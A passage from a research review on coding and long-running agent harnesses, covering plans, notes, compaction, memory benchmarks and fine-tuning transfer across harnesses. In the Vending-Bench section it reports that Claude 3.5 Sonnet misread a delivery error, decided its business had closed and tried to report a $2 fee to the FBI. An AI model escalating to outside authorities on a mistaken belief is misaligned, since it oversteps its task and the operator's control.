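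In the newer guides, visible plans are increasingly for the reader's benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests a short opening message that states the first step, and says this can make the agent seem more responsive "without changing the underlying task". The advice for GPT-6.2 does not request an explicit plan. It tells the model to carry out its next steps instead of ending its turn with a plan or a suggestion.

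Reminders to persist have lasted longer than reminders to plan. GPT-4.1 needed to be told to keep going until it had solved the problem, and OpenAI still gives GPT-6.2 a longer version of much the same instruction. Wu mentioned a similar complaint about Claude Code, that it finishes two parts out of five and asks whether to continue. Models may have learned to plan a job before they learned to finish one without being prompted.

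OpenAI still recommends written plans for very long jobs, and its *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives a template for a detailed plan file. OpenAI calls such a plan an "ExecPlan", a name it did not train Codex on. It wrote the template to keep users informed and to make the model build exactly what the plan specifies. It also recommends a plan mode in which Codex gathers context and asks questions before it changes any code. Both the template and plan mode put information into the plan that only the user has, so better training would not make them redundant.

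### What the companies' own tests can show

Anthropic and OpenAI have more data on how people use coding agents than any outside researcher. A bad default would quickly bring complaints, so Anthropic's decision to switch off the to-do list suggests that any loss on ordinary coding work is small, though not necessarily zero. The companies seldom publish the tests behind such decisions.

Wu told Willison that the team could not be completely confident that a prompt change improved results, but that it did a lot to avoid making performance worse. The team mainly tests whether the agent solves a task when given a complete task definition and the full code. Plans and notes probably add least on such tasks, because the user's request is clear and little information is missing. These tests could therefore miss a drop in performance on vague requests or on work that lasts for days.

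Companies also remove scaffolds to save money and time. A long prompt costs money at every step, although Anthropic charges only a tenth of the usual price for cached parts. Wu's team tries to keep the number of tools low so that the model can easily tell them apart. It removed two search tools because the model can search through the shell, and Wu thought the team could probably remove the file-editing tool too. They had kept that tool because it lets Claude Code show users each change for approval. A tool's presence in a product is therefore a poor guide to whether it raises the success rate.

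Both companies sell the models as well as the agents, so they have a commercial reason to say that a new model needs less help. But the post that calls context resets dead weight also reports gains from additions to the harness. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, once it had a folder for its own notes. Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, when it could filter its tools' output with code. Anthropic advises stripping down the harness by removing fixed procedures, but it is also adding general abilities that the model controls.

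### From SWE-agent to a hundred lines

Coding benchmarks provide evidence that outsiders can check. SWE-agent, released in 2024, gave a model special commands for viewing, searching and editing code. According to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), those commands added 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench over a plain shell. The later mini-SWE-agent, a loop of roughly 100 lines that gives the model only a shell, scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. People often cite the two results together as proof that strong models no longer need special tools.

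The 10.7 points are a scaffold gain, while the 74% is a single score from a newer model on a revised version of the benchmark. Measuring the newer model's gain would require running it with the special commands as well. The 74% score alone shows only that this gain cannot exceed 26 points.

Flaws in the benchmark lower that limit. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI describes on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a model at 74% has only 10 points to gain. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembers a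 fix needs neither special tools nor a plan. Most of the problems also require changes to only one file, so there is little to plan.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* provides part of the missing comparison. It tested Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the product's normal set, a shell with read-only file tools, and a single tool for running code. The tests covered 100 software issues and some self-contained computing tasks, with the model and prompts kept the same. For each agent and type of task, pass rates differed by less than three points across the tool sets, and none of the main differences was statistically significant.

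Costs varied more. On the software issues, Codex was about 20% cheaper with the single tool than with its normal tools, because the model could combine several operations in one step. Claude Code was about 14% more expensive with the single tool, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers attribute most of the extra cost to attempts that failed anyway. On the computing tasks, the single tool made Claude Code about 25% cheaper than the next cheapest option.

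These results fit the view that current agents can do without special editing tools, at least on short repairs. They do not show that the need for such tools has declined, because the experiment included no older or weaker model. Xu and colleagues' tests did include one, and its consistency improved the most with separate tools. Both comparisons varied the agent's tools but not its planning, so neither shows whether a stronger model also gains less from a written plan.

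## Long tasks where notes and memory still help the strongest models

Notes help little when an agent is repairing a single bug, because the whole job fits in the context window and the agent can reread anything it has seen. On longer jobs the model can no longer see all of its earlier work, and even the strongest models can gain a lot from a harness that preserves it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar games in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differed mainly in what they kept from the model's earlier steps, and the one that relied on written notes got the lower score.

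### When the context is not enough

A frontier model needs external memory in four situations, and a long job often involves several of them. First, the work can outgrow the context window. An agent that adds 2,500 tokens at each step, roughly a command and a few pages of output, fills a million-token window in 400 steps. Second, the work can span several sessions, each of which starts with an empty conversation. Third, several agents can share the work, and each gets information from the others only through messages or written notes. Fourth, the work can depend on facts that the agent discovers along the way, such as an undocumented limit in a supplier's software.

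An agent can use a discovered fact as long as it stays in the context, so the fourth situation creates a need for notes only when combined with one of the others. Even then, the agent may be able to look the fact up again. This is easier for coding agents, because the project folder and its version history record every change. They rarely record why the agent made a change, what it tried first or what it meant to do next, so these are most worth writing down.

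### What compaction leaves out

Suppose the agent that repaired `auth.ts` goes on to rebuild the whole login system. After some hours its history reaches 900,000 tokens, and the harness replaces it with a 3,000-token summary. Four things in that history might be affected as follows.

| In the history | In the summary | How the agent can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 lines of test output | "All but two login tests pass" | Run the tests again |
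| The code of 30 files | The names of the main files | Open the files again |
| A cache that failed because two servers' clocks differ by 40 seconds | "Sessions are not cached" | Repeat an hour of work |
| The user's remark that one client's contract requires 12-hour sessions | Nothing | Ask the user, if the agent knows to ask |

Losing the first two barely affects the agent. The third loss is worse, because "Sessions are not cached" looks like an unfinished job, and the agent may rebuild the faulty cache. The fourth is the most dangerous, because a 12-hour session looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it. The agent may "correct" it, and every test will still pass.

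Developers can reduce these losses by changing the prompt that produces the summary. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of Anthropic's advice, recommends first making the summary capture everything relevant, then trimming it. A lighter method deletes only old tool results. In the example, it would remove the test output and the code, which are easy to get back, and keep the two facts that are hard to recover.

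No prompt removes the guesswork, though, because Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic observes in introducing its 2026 post *The components of agent memory*. The post describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

Losses also accumulate, because each new summary condenses the last one. If a fact has an independent 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). In practice the chances are not independent, since a model that judges a fact important once will probably do so again. A fact in a file that the harness never summarises avoids this risk, provided the agent reads the file.

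### Two harnesses for the same games

The benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. People can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with human players, so a score of 60% does not mean the agent finished 60% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets the model carry forward visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

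OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described two ways the first arrangement, the official harness, loses information. The harness discarded all private reasoning after every action, leaving the model only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again before each move, and it gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

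ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings in both harnesses, on unpublished games. The difference column is calculated from the scores.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
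| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The widely quoted 37-point gap compares the best result in each harness, and these come from different reasoning settings. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column could be due to chance, but the gaps between harnesses are too large for that.

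### How much of the gap is memory?

Memory, in a broad sense, probably accounts for almost all of the difference the adapter makes. ARC Prize enables no extra tools by default, and its description of the adapter mentions no plan, hint or knowledge of the games. The adapter changes how much the model can use of its own past.

The comparison is much less informative about notes. Both harnesses have a memory, and the one with model-written notes did worse. ARC Prize did not run Astra without notes, so we can't tell how many points the notes added. The scores do show that visible notes plus a truncated transcript preserved far less of what Astra needed than retained reasoning plus compaction did.

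They also don't show which of the adapter's two features mattered more, because OpenAI and ARC Prize report adapter scores only with both switched on. In the bottom row of the table, the adapter adds 61.5 points at the "none" setting. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the model has none to lose between moves, so most of the gain must come from compaction or some other property of the adapter.

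Another odd result is that Astra did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). A model that cannot reason privately may put more of its thinking into visible text, which the harness keeps, while private reasoning is lost after each move. This is a guess, and one run per setting is weak evidence for it.

Unfamiliarity may also account for part of the gap. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and to continue from a compacted history, so the Standard harness both deprives Astra of information and puts it in a situation unlike its training. Chen, Shen and their co-authors saw something similar with their small courier model, which was trained on ordinary prompts and did worse when given richer memories. The ARC-AGI-3 results cannot distinguish the effect of unfamiliarity from that of missing information.

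The gap narrows from 80.5 points at low reasoning to 35.9 at the maximum. Astra can evidently make up for some of its lost memory by thinking harder before each move, but this takes more time and money. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and its runs were about 3.66 times faster overall.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets ran, including The Next Web in its launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

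### What Astra wrote in its notes

ARC Prize found Astra's notes in the Standard harness unusually precise and dense. In one game the model invented a shorthand for a mechanism with adjustable arms, listed the screen position of each control, and wrote down a plan to extend one arm to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1. In another game it recorded the turn, its location, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. A person who can see the game can follow most of these notes.

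Even good notes therefore lost something that the preserved reasoning kept. The missing information may well have been whatever the model had not predicted it would need, such as a half-worked-out rule or a rejected explanation. That would be the same problem as with the abandoned cache in the invented example.

In a further experiment, a harness called PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox for running its own code. Astra kept persistent notes and wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw. These programs are a form of external memory that can also be run. ARC Prize warns that the results reflect the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad.

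### Hand-built harnesses on the same benchmark

Very high scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not always reflect better memory. ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because they can contain their builder's knowledge of the games. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter differs because it uses general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex.

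Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%. The self-reported score comes from replacing the whole harness, so it doesn't show how much memory contributed.

The cleanest test of memory on these games is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which compares results with memory on and off. The revisable memory raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 15 points, a sizeable gain but much smaller than the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses.

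### Progress files and feature lists

Programmers met the same problem earlier, when they asked agents to build whole applications. In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), Anthropic took inspiration from human engineers as it sought to help agents make steady progress across many context windows. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), agents without such help lost their memory between sessions, left features half finished, repeated work and declared projects complete too early.

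Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the post, reduces these to two failures. In the first, the agent tries to build everything at once and runs out of context with the product half-finished. In the second, an agent in a later session sees that much of the work exists and concludes the job is done.

Anthropic's remedy was the two-agent harness that its engineer later replaced. The first agent, the initializer, runs once. It turns a short request, such as a copy of the chat program Slack, into a set of files:

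- a list of more than 200 features in JSON, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests
- a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`
- a script that starts the development environment
- a Git repository, which stores every version of the code

In each session, the second agent then adds features incrementally, tests the application in a real browser with an automation tool, and leaves the code in a clean state for the next session. AI Engineer (2026) adds that the team chose JSON for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite it. The engineers worried about this because a list that the agent can freely rewrite does little to stop it from ending the task early.

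The feature list gives the agent information and also guides how the agent works. Without a record, an agent starting a new session would have to retest all 200 features to find out which ones work, which would be slow. But a better model might not need the rule that it should work on one feature at a time. Anthropic's later simplifications fit this distinction. They removed the one-feature sprints, but the harness still had to carry information forward.

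Engineers developed the method by watching runs fail and fixing the problems they saw, so their experience is good evidence of the failures but weaker evidence of how much the method helps. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added in their products makes the method recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

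### Anthropic's memory tool

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives figures for a more general form of memory. It introduced the memory tool and context editing, which clears old tool calls and results when the conversation nears its limit. On an internal set of search tasks, the two together improved performance by 39% over the baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29%.

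If these are relative improvements, the memory tool raised the score about 8% above what context editing alone achieved (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). Most of the gain came from deleting text. Anthropic reports no run with the memory tool alone, so the notes might have added more or less if the old results had stayed in the context. It also does not give the baseline score or the number of tasks.

In a separate test of web searches lasting 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs in which they would otherwise have run out of context. Results like these depend on the length of the job, because an agent that finishes in ten turns has few stale results to delete.

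On BrowseComp-Plus, a notes folder added about 7 points to Sonnet 4.5's score, a second estimate of how much notes help that model on search tasks and similar to the first. Anthropic has not published a matching figure for its newest models, but its *Context editing* lists the feature for every supported Claude model and uses Opus 5.5 in its example. The company has switched off the to-do list on its newest models but still offers them tools for managing context.

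### A simulated year with a scratchpad

Some benchmarks force the model to rely on notes by deleting its history. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated company for a year. It accepts contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed job. With about a third of the clients, the amount of work at least triples once the agent accepts a contract, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet.

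The model sees only the last 20 turns of its history and a scratchpad, which the harness inserts into its instructions at every turn. He and colleagues ran twelve models three times each and concluded that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
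| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between notes per turn and final funds is about 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of this correlation comes from the top three models. Among the other nine it falls to about 0.33, which is weak evidence of a relationship in so small a group. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as Opus 4.6 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and never went bankrupt.

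Writing notes was not enough, because the models sometimes ignored them or let them go out of date. In one logged run, Sonnet wrote a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible, along with a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Its notes still listed the company's balance as $152,000 when it was actually −$3,000. Grok 4.20 recorded that it had one month of money left, then accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully.

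Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. Within about ten turns, it had worked out how the simulation behaved. It settled on a way of working by about turn 20 and flagged the bad clients by about turn 25. In one run, it still accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. He et al. describe coherence over a long task as a chain in which the agent has to notice a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it. Because the harness retrieved the notes automatically, Sonnet's and Grok's worst failures were in acting on them.

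YC-Bench has no run without the scratchpad, so it cannot show how much the notes contributed to the results. The best models also carried out three to four times as many actions overall, and a model that checks its contracts carefully would probably earn more with or without notes. The scratchpad held the agent's only lasting notes, but it was less essential than that suggests, because the agent could run a command at any time to list its successes and failures with each client. A note about a bad client mainly saved the agent from running that command.

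He and colleagues also varied how many turns of history the model kept. Three of four models did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 Mini had more than twice as much money as with 20. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, did best with 20. All four did worse with 40 or 50 turns than at their best setting. GPT-5.4 wrote the most notes of any model, so it may have needed less of the raw history. He and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that it issued fewer commands per turn and completed fewer contracts with 30 turns.

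### When forgetting is not the problem

An older benchmark shows that a long task can go wrong for reasons that no memory would fix. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, with their history capped at 30,000 tokens in most runs. They could also use a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable database, but had to fetch their notes themselves.

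Backlund and Petersson then varied the length of the history for GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time. Agents with 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those with 10,000, and both groups used the note-taking tools about equally often. The experiment changed the transcript and left the notes in place, so it shows that a long context can hurt a weak model, but it isn't the memory ablation it is sometimes cited as.

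If the models had failed because they forgot, their sales should have stopped soon after their history filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date the history filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its history filled up, on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

The usual cause was that the agent misread a supplier's email. It tried to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived, and then treated the resulting error as a disaster. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report its continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. A notes file would have preserved this false conclusion just as it would a true one. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists repairable memory among the things that long-running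 agents need, which matters for this kind of error.

Sonnet's notes in Vending-Bench worked differently from those in YC-Bench. It wrote a long summary of sales and stock every day but never read any of them back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may still have helped it reason, much as a chain of thought does. The human who played the same game used the scratchpad to save suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which are tedious to find again.

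### Notes against a product's own context management

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave the strongest models a harder version of this test in June 2026. An agent starts with $1 million and runs a software company for 500 simulated days. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the history and leaves only the general instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Three of the sixteen models ended their best run with more than the initial $1 million: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million).

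The agent could query 19 database tables covering customers, payments and past settings, so it had little need to keep records in its memory file and used the file to better effect for strategy. Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run, and its memos, like those of Opus 4.8, set out what to do if conditions changed. Opus 4.7 settled early on spending less and waiting, and its best run ended with about $71,000.

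Chen and her co-authors had little choice but to clear the history, because two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, had not managed the context reliably over 500 days. They also tried the model makers' own products. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the minimal harness with the memory file, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex than in that same minimal harness. This is nearly the opposite of the ARC-AGI-3 result, where the maker's context management did much better than visible notes.

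The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Running agents in Claude Code and Codex changed much more than their memory. The agents took far fewer turns per simulated day, which Chen and colleagues suspect was because the products' prompts were written for software engineering. The tasks also differ in what a weekly note must record, since a page of text can hold a business plan but may not capture a half-formed theory about the rules of a game.

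The memory file did not guarantee good strategy. A fixed rule that used no language model earned $15.8 million, more than any agent, although the researchers had searched many versions of the rule to find the best one. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with, so the long horizon explains only some of the difficulty. CEO-Bench includes no runs without the memory file.

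### Who writes the notes, and who brings them back

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) removed the memory from several agents that operate a phone, including Agent-S2. Without its long-term memory, a collection of tips and shortcuts from earlier attempts, Agent-S2 solved 25% of the tasks instead of 45%. Agents that also lost their short-term memory were essentially unusable. The scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which favours a memory that carries lessons from one attempt to the next.

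This test compared memory designs and did not rank models by strength, but the difference between the two losses fits the pattern in the other cases. The agents could manage without the tips, which held advice, though less well. Nothing could replace short-term memory, which held facts from the current task, such as a price the agent had to copy into another app.

The cases also differ in who decides what to keep.

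| System | What the agent loses | Who decides what to keep | Who brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 | Private reasoning and the oldest moves | The model | The harness, at every move |
| Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 | Detail in long histories | The provider's software and the model | The provider's software |
| Anthropic's feature list | The whole conversation between sessions | The developer sets the format, the model fills it in | The agent, at the start of a session |
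| YC-Bench | Everything older than 20 turns | The model | The harness, at every turn |
| Vending-Bench | Everything older than 30,000 tokens | The model | The model, if it asks |
| CEO-Bench | The whole history every week | The model | The harness, every week |

When the model decides what to write down, the value of its notes depends on its judgement. Every model in YC-Bench had instructions to save its strategy and write reusable rules, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote nothing and GPT-5.4 wrote 10.6 notes per 100 turns. This kind of memory should favour strong models, because choosing which facts to keep is difficult. A format set by the developer helps weaker models more, since even a poor note-taker can change a flag from false to true. However, the format keeps only what the developer thought to include.

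### Does the gain fall when the information does not fit?

No study here shows that notes and memory help stronger models less on long tasks, and the limited evidence leans the other way. On ARC-AGI-3, the revisable memory helped Opus 4.8 more than GPT-5.6 Terra, although Opus was already ahead. OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, a 25-point gain that closed 29% of its gap to a perfect score. The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at its maximum setting, closing 96% of its gap. Astra and Sol played different sets of games, and OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, so the comparison suggests only which model gained more, not by how much.

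The main evidence that memory may help stronger models less comes from one model, Astra, which lost less from the Standard harness when it could reason longer. A future model might reconstruct a whole game from a few notes before every move, and the gain from memory would then shrink even where information is missing. That can work in a game with fixed rules, but a model cannot infer a contract clause that a user mentioned once. Even where reconstruction works, it is unlikely to be the cheaper way to run an agent.

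Researchers could test this on YC-Bench with small changes. They would run weak and strong models with the scratchpad, without it, and with an automatic log written by the harness. They would then repeat all three conditions without the command that lists each client's record. If strong models mainly need the missing facts, the automatic log should help them almost as much as their own notes. If their advantage comes from knowing what to write, removing the scratchpad should hurt them more than it hurts the weak models, and the log should recover only part of the loss.

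## Whether training moves planning from the scaffold into the model

A planning scaffold may help a newer model less because training has taught the model to plan, or only because the model fails less often. If training has taught it to plan, the scaffold should add less even on tasks that the model and its predecessor find equally hard, and the model should plan without being asked. If it has learned more than one product's routine, the skill should also carry over to another harness. Most of the evidence comes from tests of this last prediction, and it suggests that only part of the skill carries over.

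### How a harness's habits enter the weights

Fine-tuning models on agent trajectories is older than today's coding agents. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned small PaLM models on ReAct trajectories in 2022, and in 2023 FireAct and AgentTuning fine-tuned open models on trajectories from GPT-4.

Training starts with tasks that a program can check, such as software issues with tests. An agent attempts each task in a harness, and the developers record the instructions, the tool definitions, and every command and result. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the runs that passed the tests and split each one into samples that pair the model's full input at one step with its output. Training then adjusts the weights to make that output more likely given that input.

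In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt i earns a reward R_i of 1 or 0. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

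Both methods teach the model from text that the harness shaped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) expresses this as

π_θ(a | o) = LLM_θ(a | harness(o)), with a in A_harness

where π_θ is the agent's behaviour, θ the model's weights, o the raw observation, harness(o) the prompt that the harness makes from it, and A_harness the set of actions the harness allows. Suppose every successful run began with a call to a to-do tool. Training makes that call more likely whether or not the list contributed to the success, and in a harness without the tool the same habit produces an error.

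The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model, describes such habits. A model trained in a single harness often produced commands that a harness with a different format could not read. It also did worse when the new harness arranged the history in a different order.

### Fine-tuned models in unfamiliar harnesses

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured this loss for coding agents that run in a terminal. They built a program that translates messages between a harness and its model, so that they could run any model in Claude Code without changing Claude Code. They tested four open models that other developers had fine-tuned, and the two base models those came from. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on trajectories from OpenHands, an open-source harness, and the other two on different collections. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified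 issues each model solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

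Thangarajah et al. conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because each base model's scores span fewer points than any fine-tuned model's. But the Qwen3-32B base model loses a larger share of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent (72%) than SERA (51%) or SWE-Lego (29%). The fine-tuned models beat their base models in 11 of the 12 pairings outside OpenHands, so fine-tuning taught them something that carried over, though less than their OpenHands scores suggest. Those scores come from earlier publications, which may have used a different turn limit from the 100 that Thangarajah et al. allowed.

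The three researchers attribute much of the loss to planning conventions, such as how an agent divides up the work and when it stops exploring and starts editing. But the largest loss, SWE-Lego's fall to 8.4% in OpenCode, occurred because OpenCode could not read its commands, so most runs contained no usable action. The researchers acknowledge that the harnesses also differ in their tool formats and in how they manage turns and context, and that their design does not fully isolate planning.

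### Training on another model's plans

The first test of the planning explanation varied only the plan. In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of the issues with no plan, 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger planner has often already found the cause of the bug, so the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plan combines better planning with a better diagnosis. The planner could also explore the code for up to 500 turns before the 100 turns of repair began.

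They then had GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, solve issues in Claude Code by planning first and carrying out the plan. They kept 576 successful runs and used them to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, one on only the planning phase and the other on both phases. The fine-tuning data came only from Claude Code, so it didn't include the other harnesses in their next test.

| Harness | Base, no plan | Base, own plan | Fine-tuned on both phases, no plan | Fine-tuned on both phases, own plan |
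|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, training version | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Code, newer version | not run | not run | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Without a plan, fine-tuning added 10.0 points in Claude Code, but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, which were new to the model. The OpenCode gain amounts to eight more issues solved out of 500, which could be chance. Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but they compare the fine-tuned model with a plan to the base model without one. They call the result a structural skill and not memorisation of one harness. The numbers fit a weaker claim, that the model learned some general skill but more that was specific to Claude Code.

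The same table allows a rough test of internalisation. In Claude Code, writing a plan first added 5.4 points for the base model and 3.0 for the fine-tuned one. It lowered the score of the version trained only on the planning phase by 0.6 points, from 53.8% to 53.2%. The two trained versions had fewer failures to repair, but if a plan had still repaired the same share of them, the gains would have been about 4.5 and 4.4 points. The smaller actual gains are consistent with internalisation, but gaps of this size in single runs are weak evidence. In OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a plan helped the fine-tuned model slightly more than the base model, so any internalisation seems confined to the harness used in training.

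The version trained only on planning solved 11 percentage points more of the issues than the base model, even though its training data contained no repairs. Thangarajah and his co-authors infer that it learned how Claude Code organises work. But the 576 runs it was trained on contain 14,162 planning samples, or about 25 per issue, and most of these must consist of searching and reading code. The model may therefore mainly have learned to explore code well with Claude Code's tools. To separate these explanations, the researchers suggest fine-tuning on repairs alone or on deliberately poor plans.

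### How much of the skill carries over

Other training studies also find that only part of the gain transfers, and how much varies. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5–57.9% of software issues in the harness they had trained in, either OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent, and 19.0–28.0% in the other one. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained in the ZeroClaw harness improved from 32.5% to 46.0% there. In two harnesses it had not seen, it improved from 11.4% to 14.7% (OpenClaw) and from 12.2% to 16.8% (Codex). The gain in points was three to four times larger in ZeroClaw, but the gains relative to the starting scores were much closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex.

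The evidence is mixed for the obvious remedy, training in several harnesses at once. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, used recordings from four harnesses to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Depending on which of two ways they used to compare rewards, reinforcement learning changed average success by +0.48 or +0.77 points in the four training harnesses, and by −0.03 or +0.13 points in a fifth harness that the model had not seen. The choice of harness mattered far more, with average success ranging from 2.14% to 9.27%.

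Le and colleagues also counted how often the agent searched, edited and tested. The mix of actions differed at least 59 times more between harnesses than between the model before and after reinforcement learning. The experiment is a poor test of strong agents, because the model failed more than 90% of the issues in every harness. The training was also limited to a fixed set of recordings from 183 tasks, and the team did not compare it with training in a single harness. Nex-N1, in the table above, had trained on a mixture of formats and did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but much worse in the other two harnesses.

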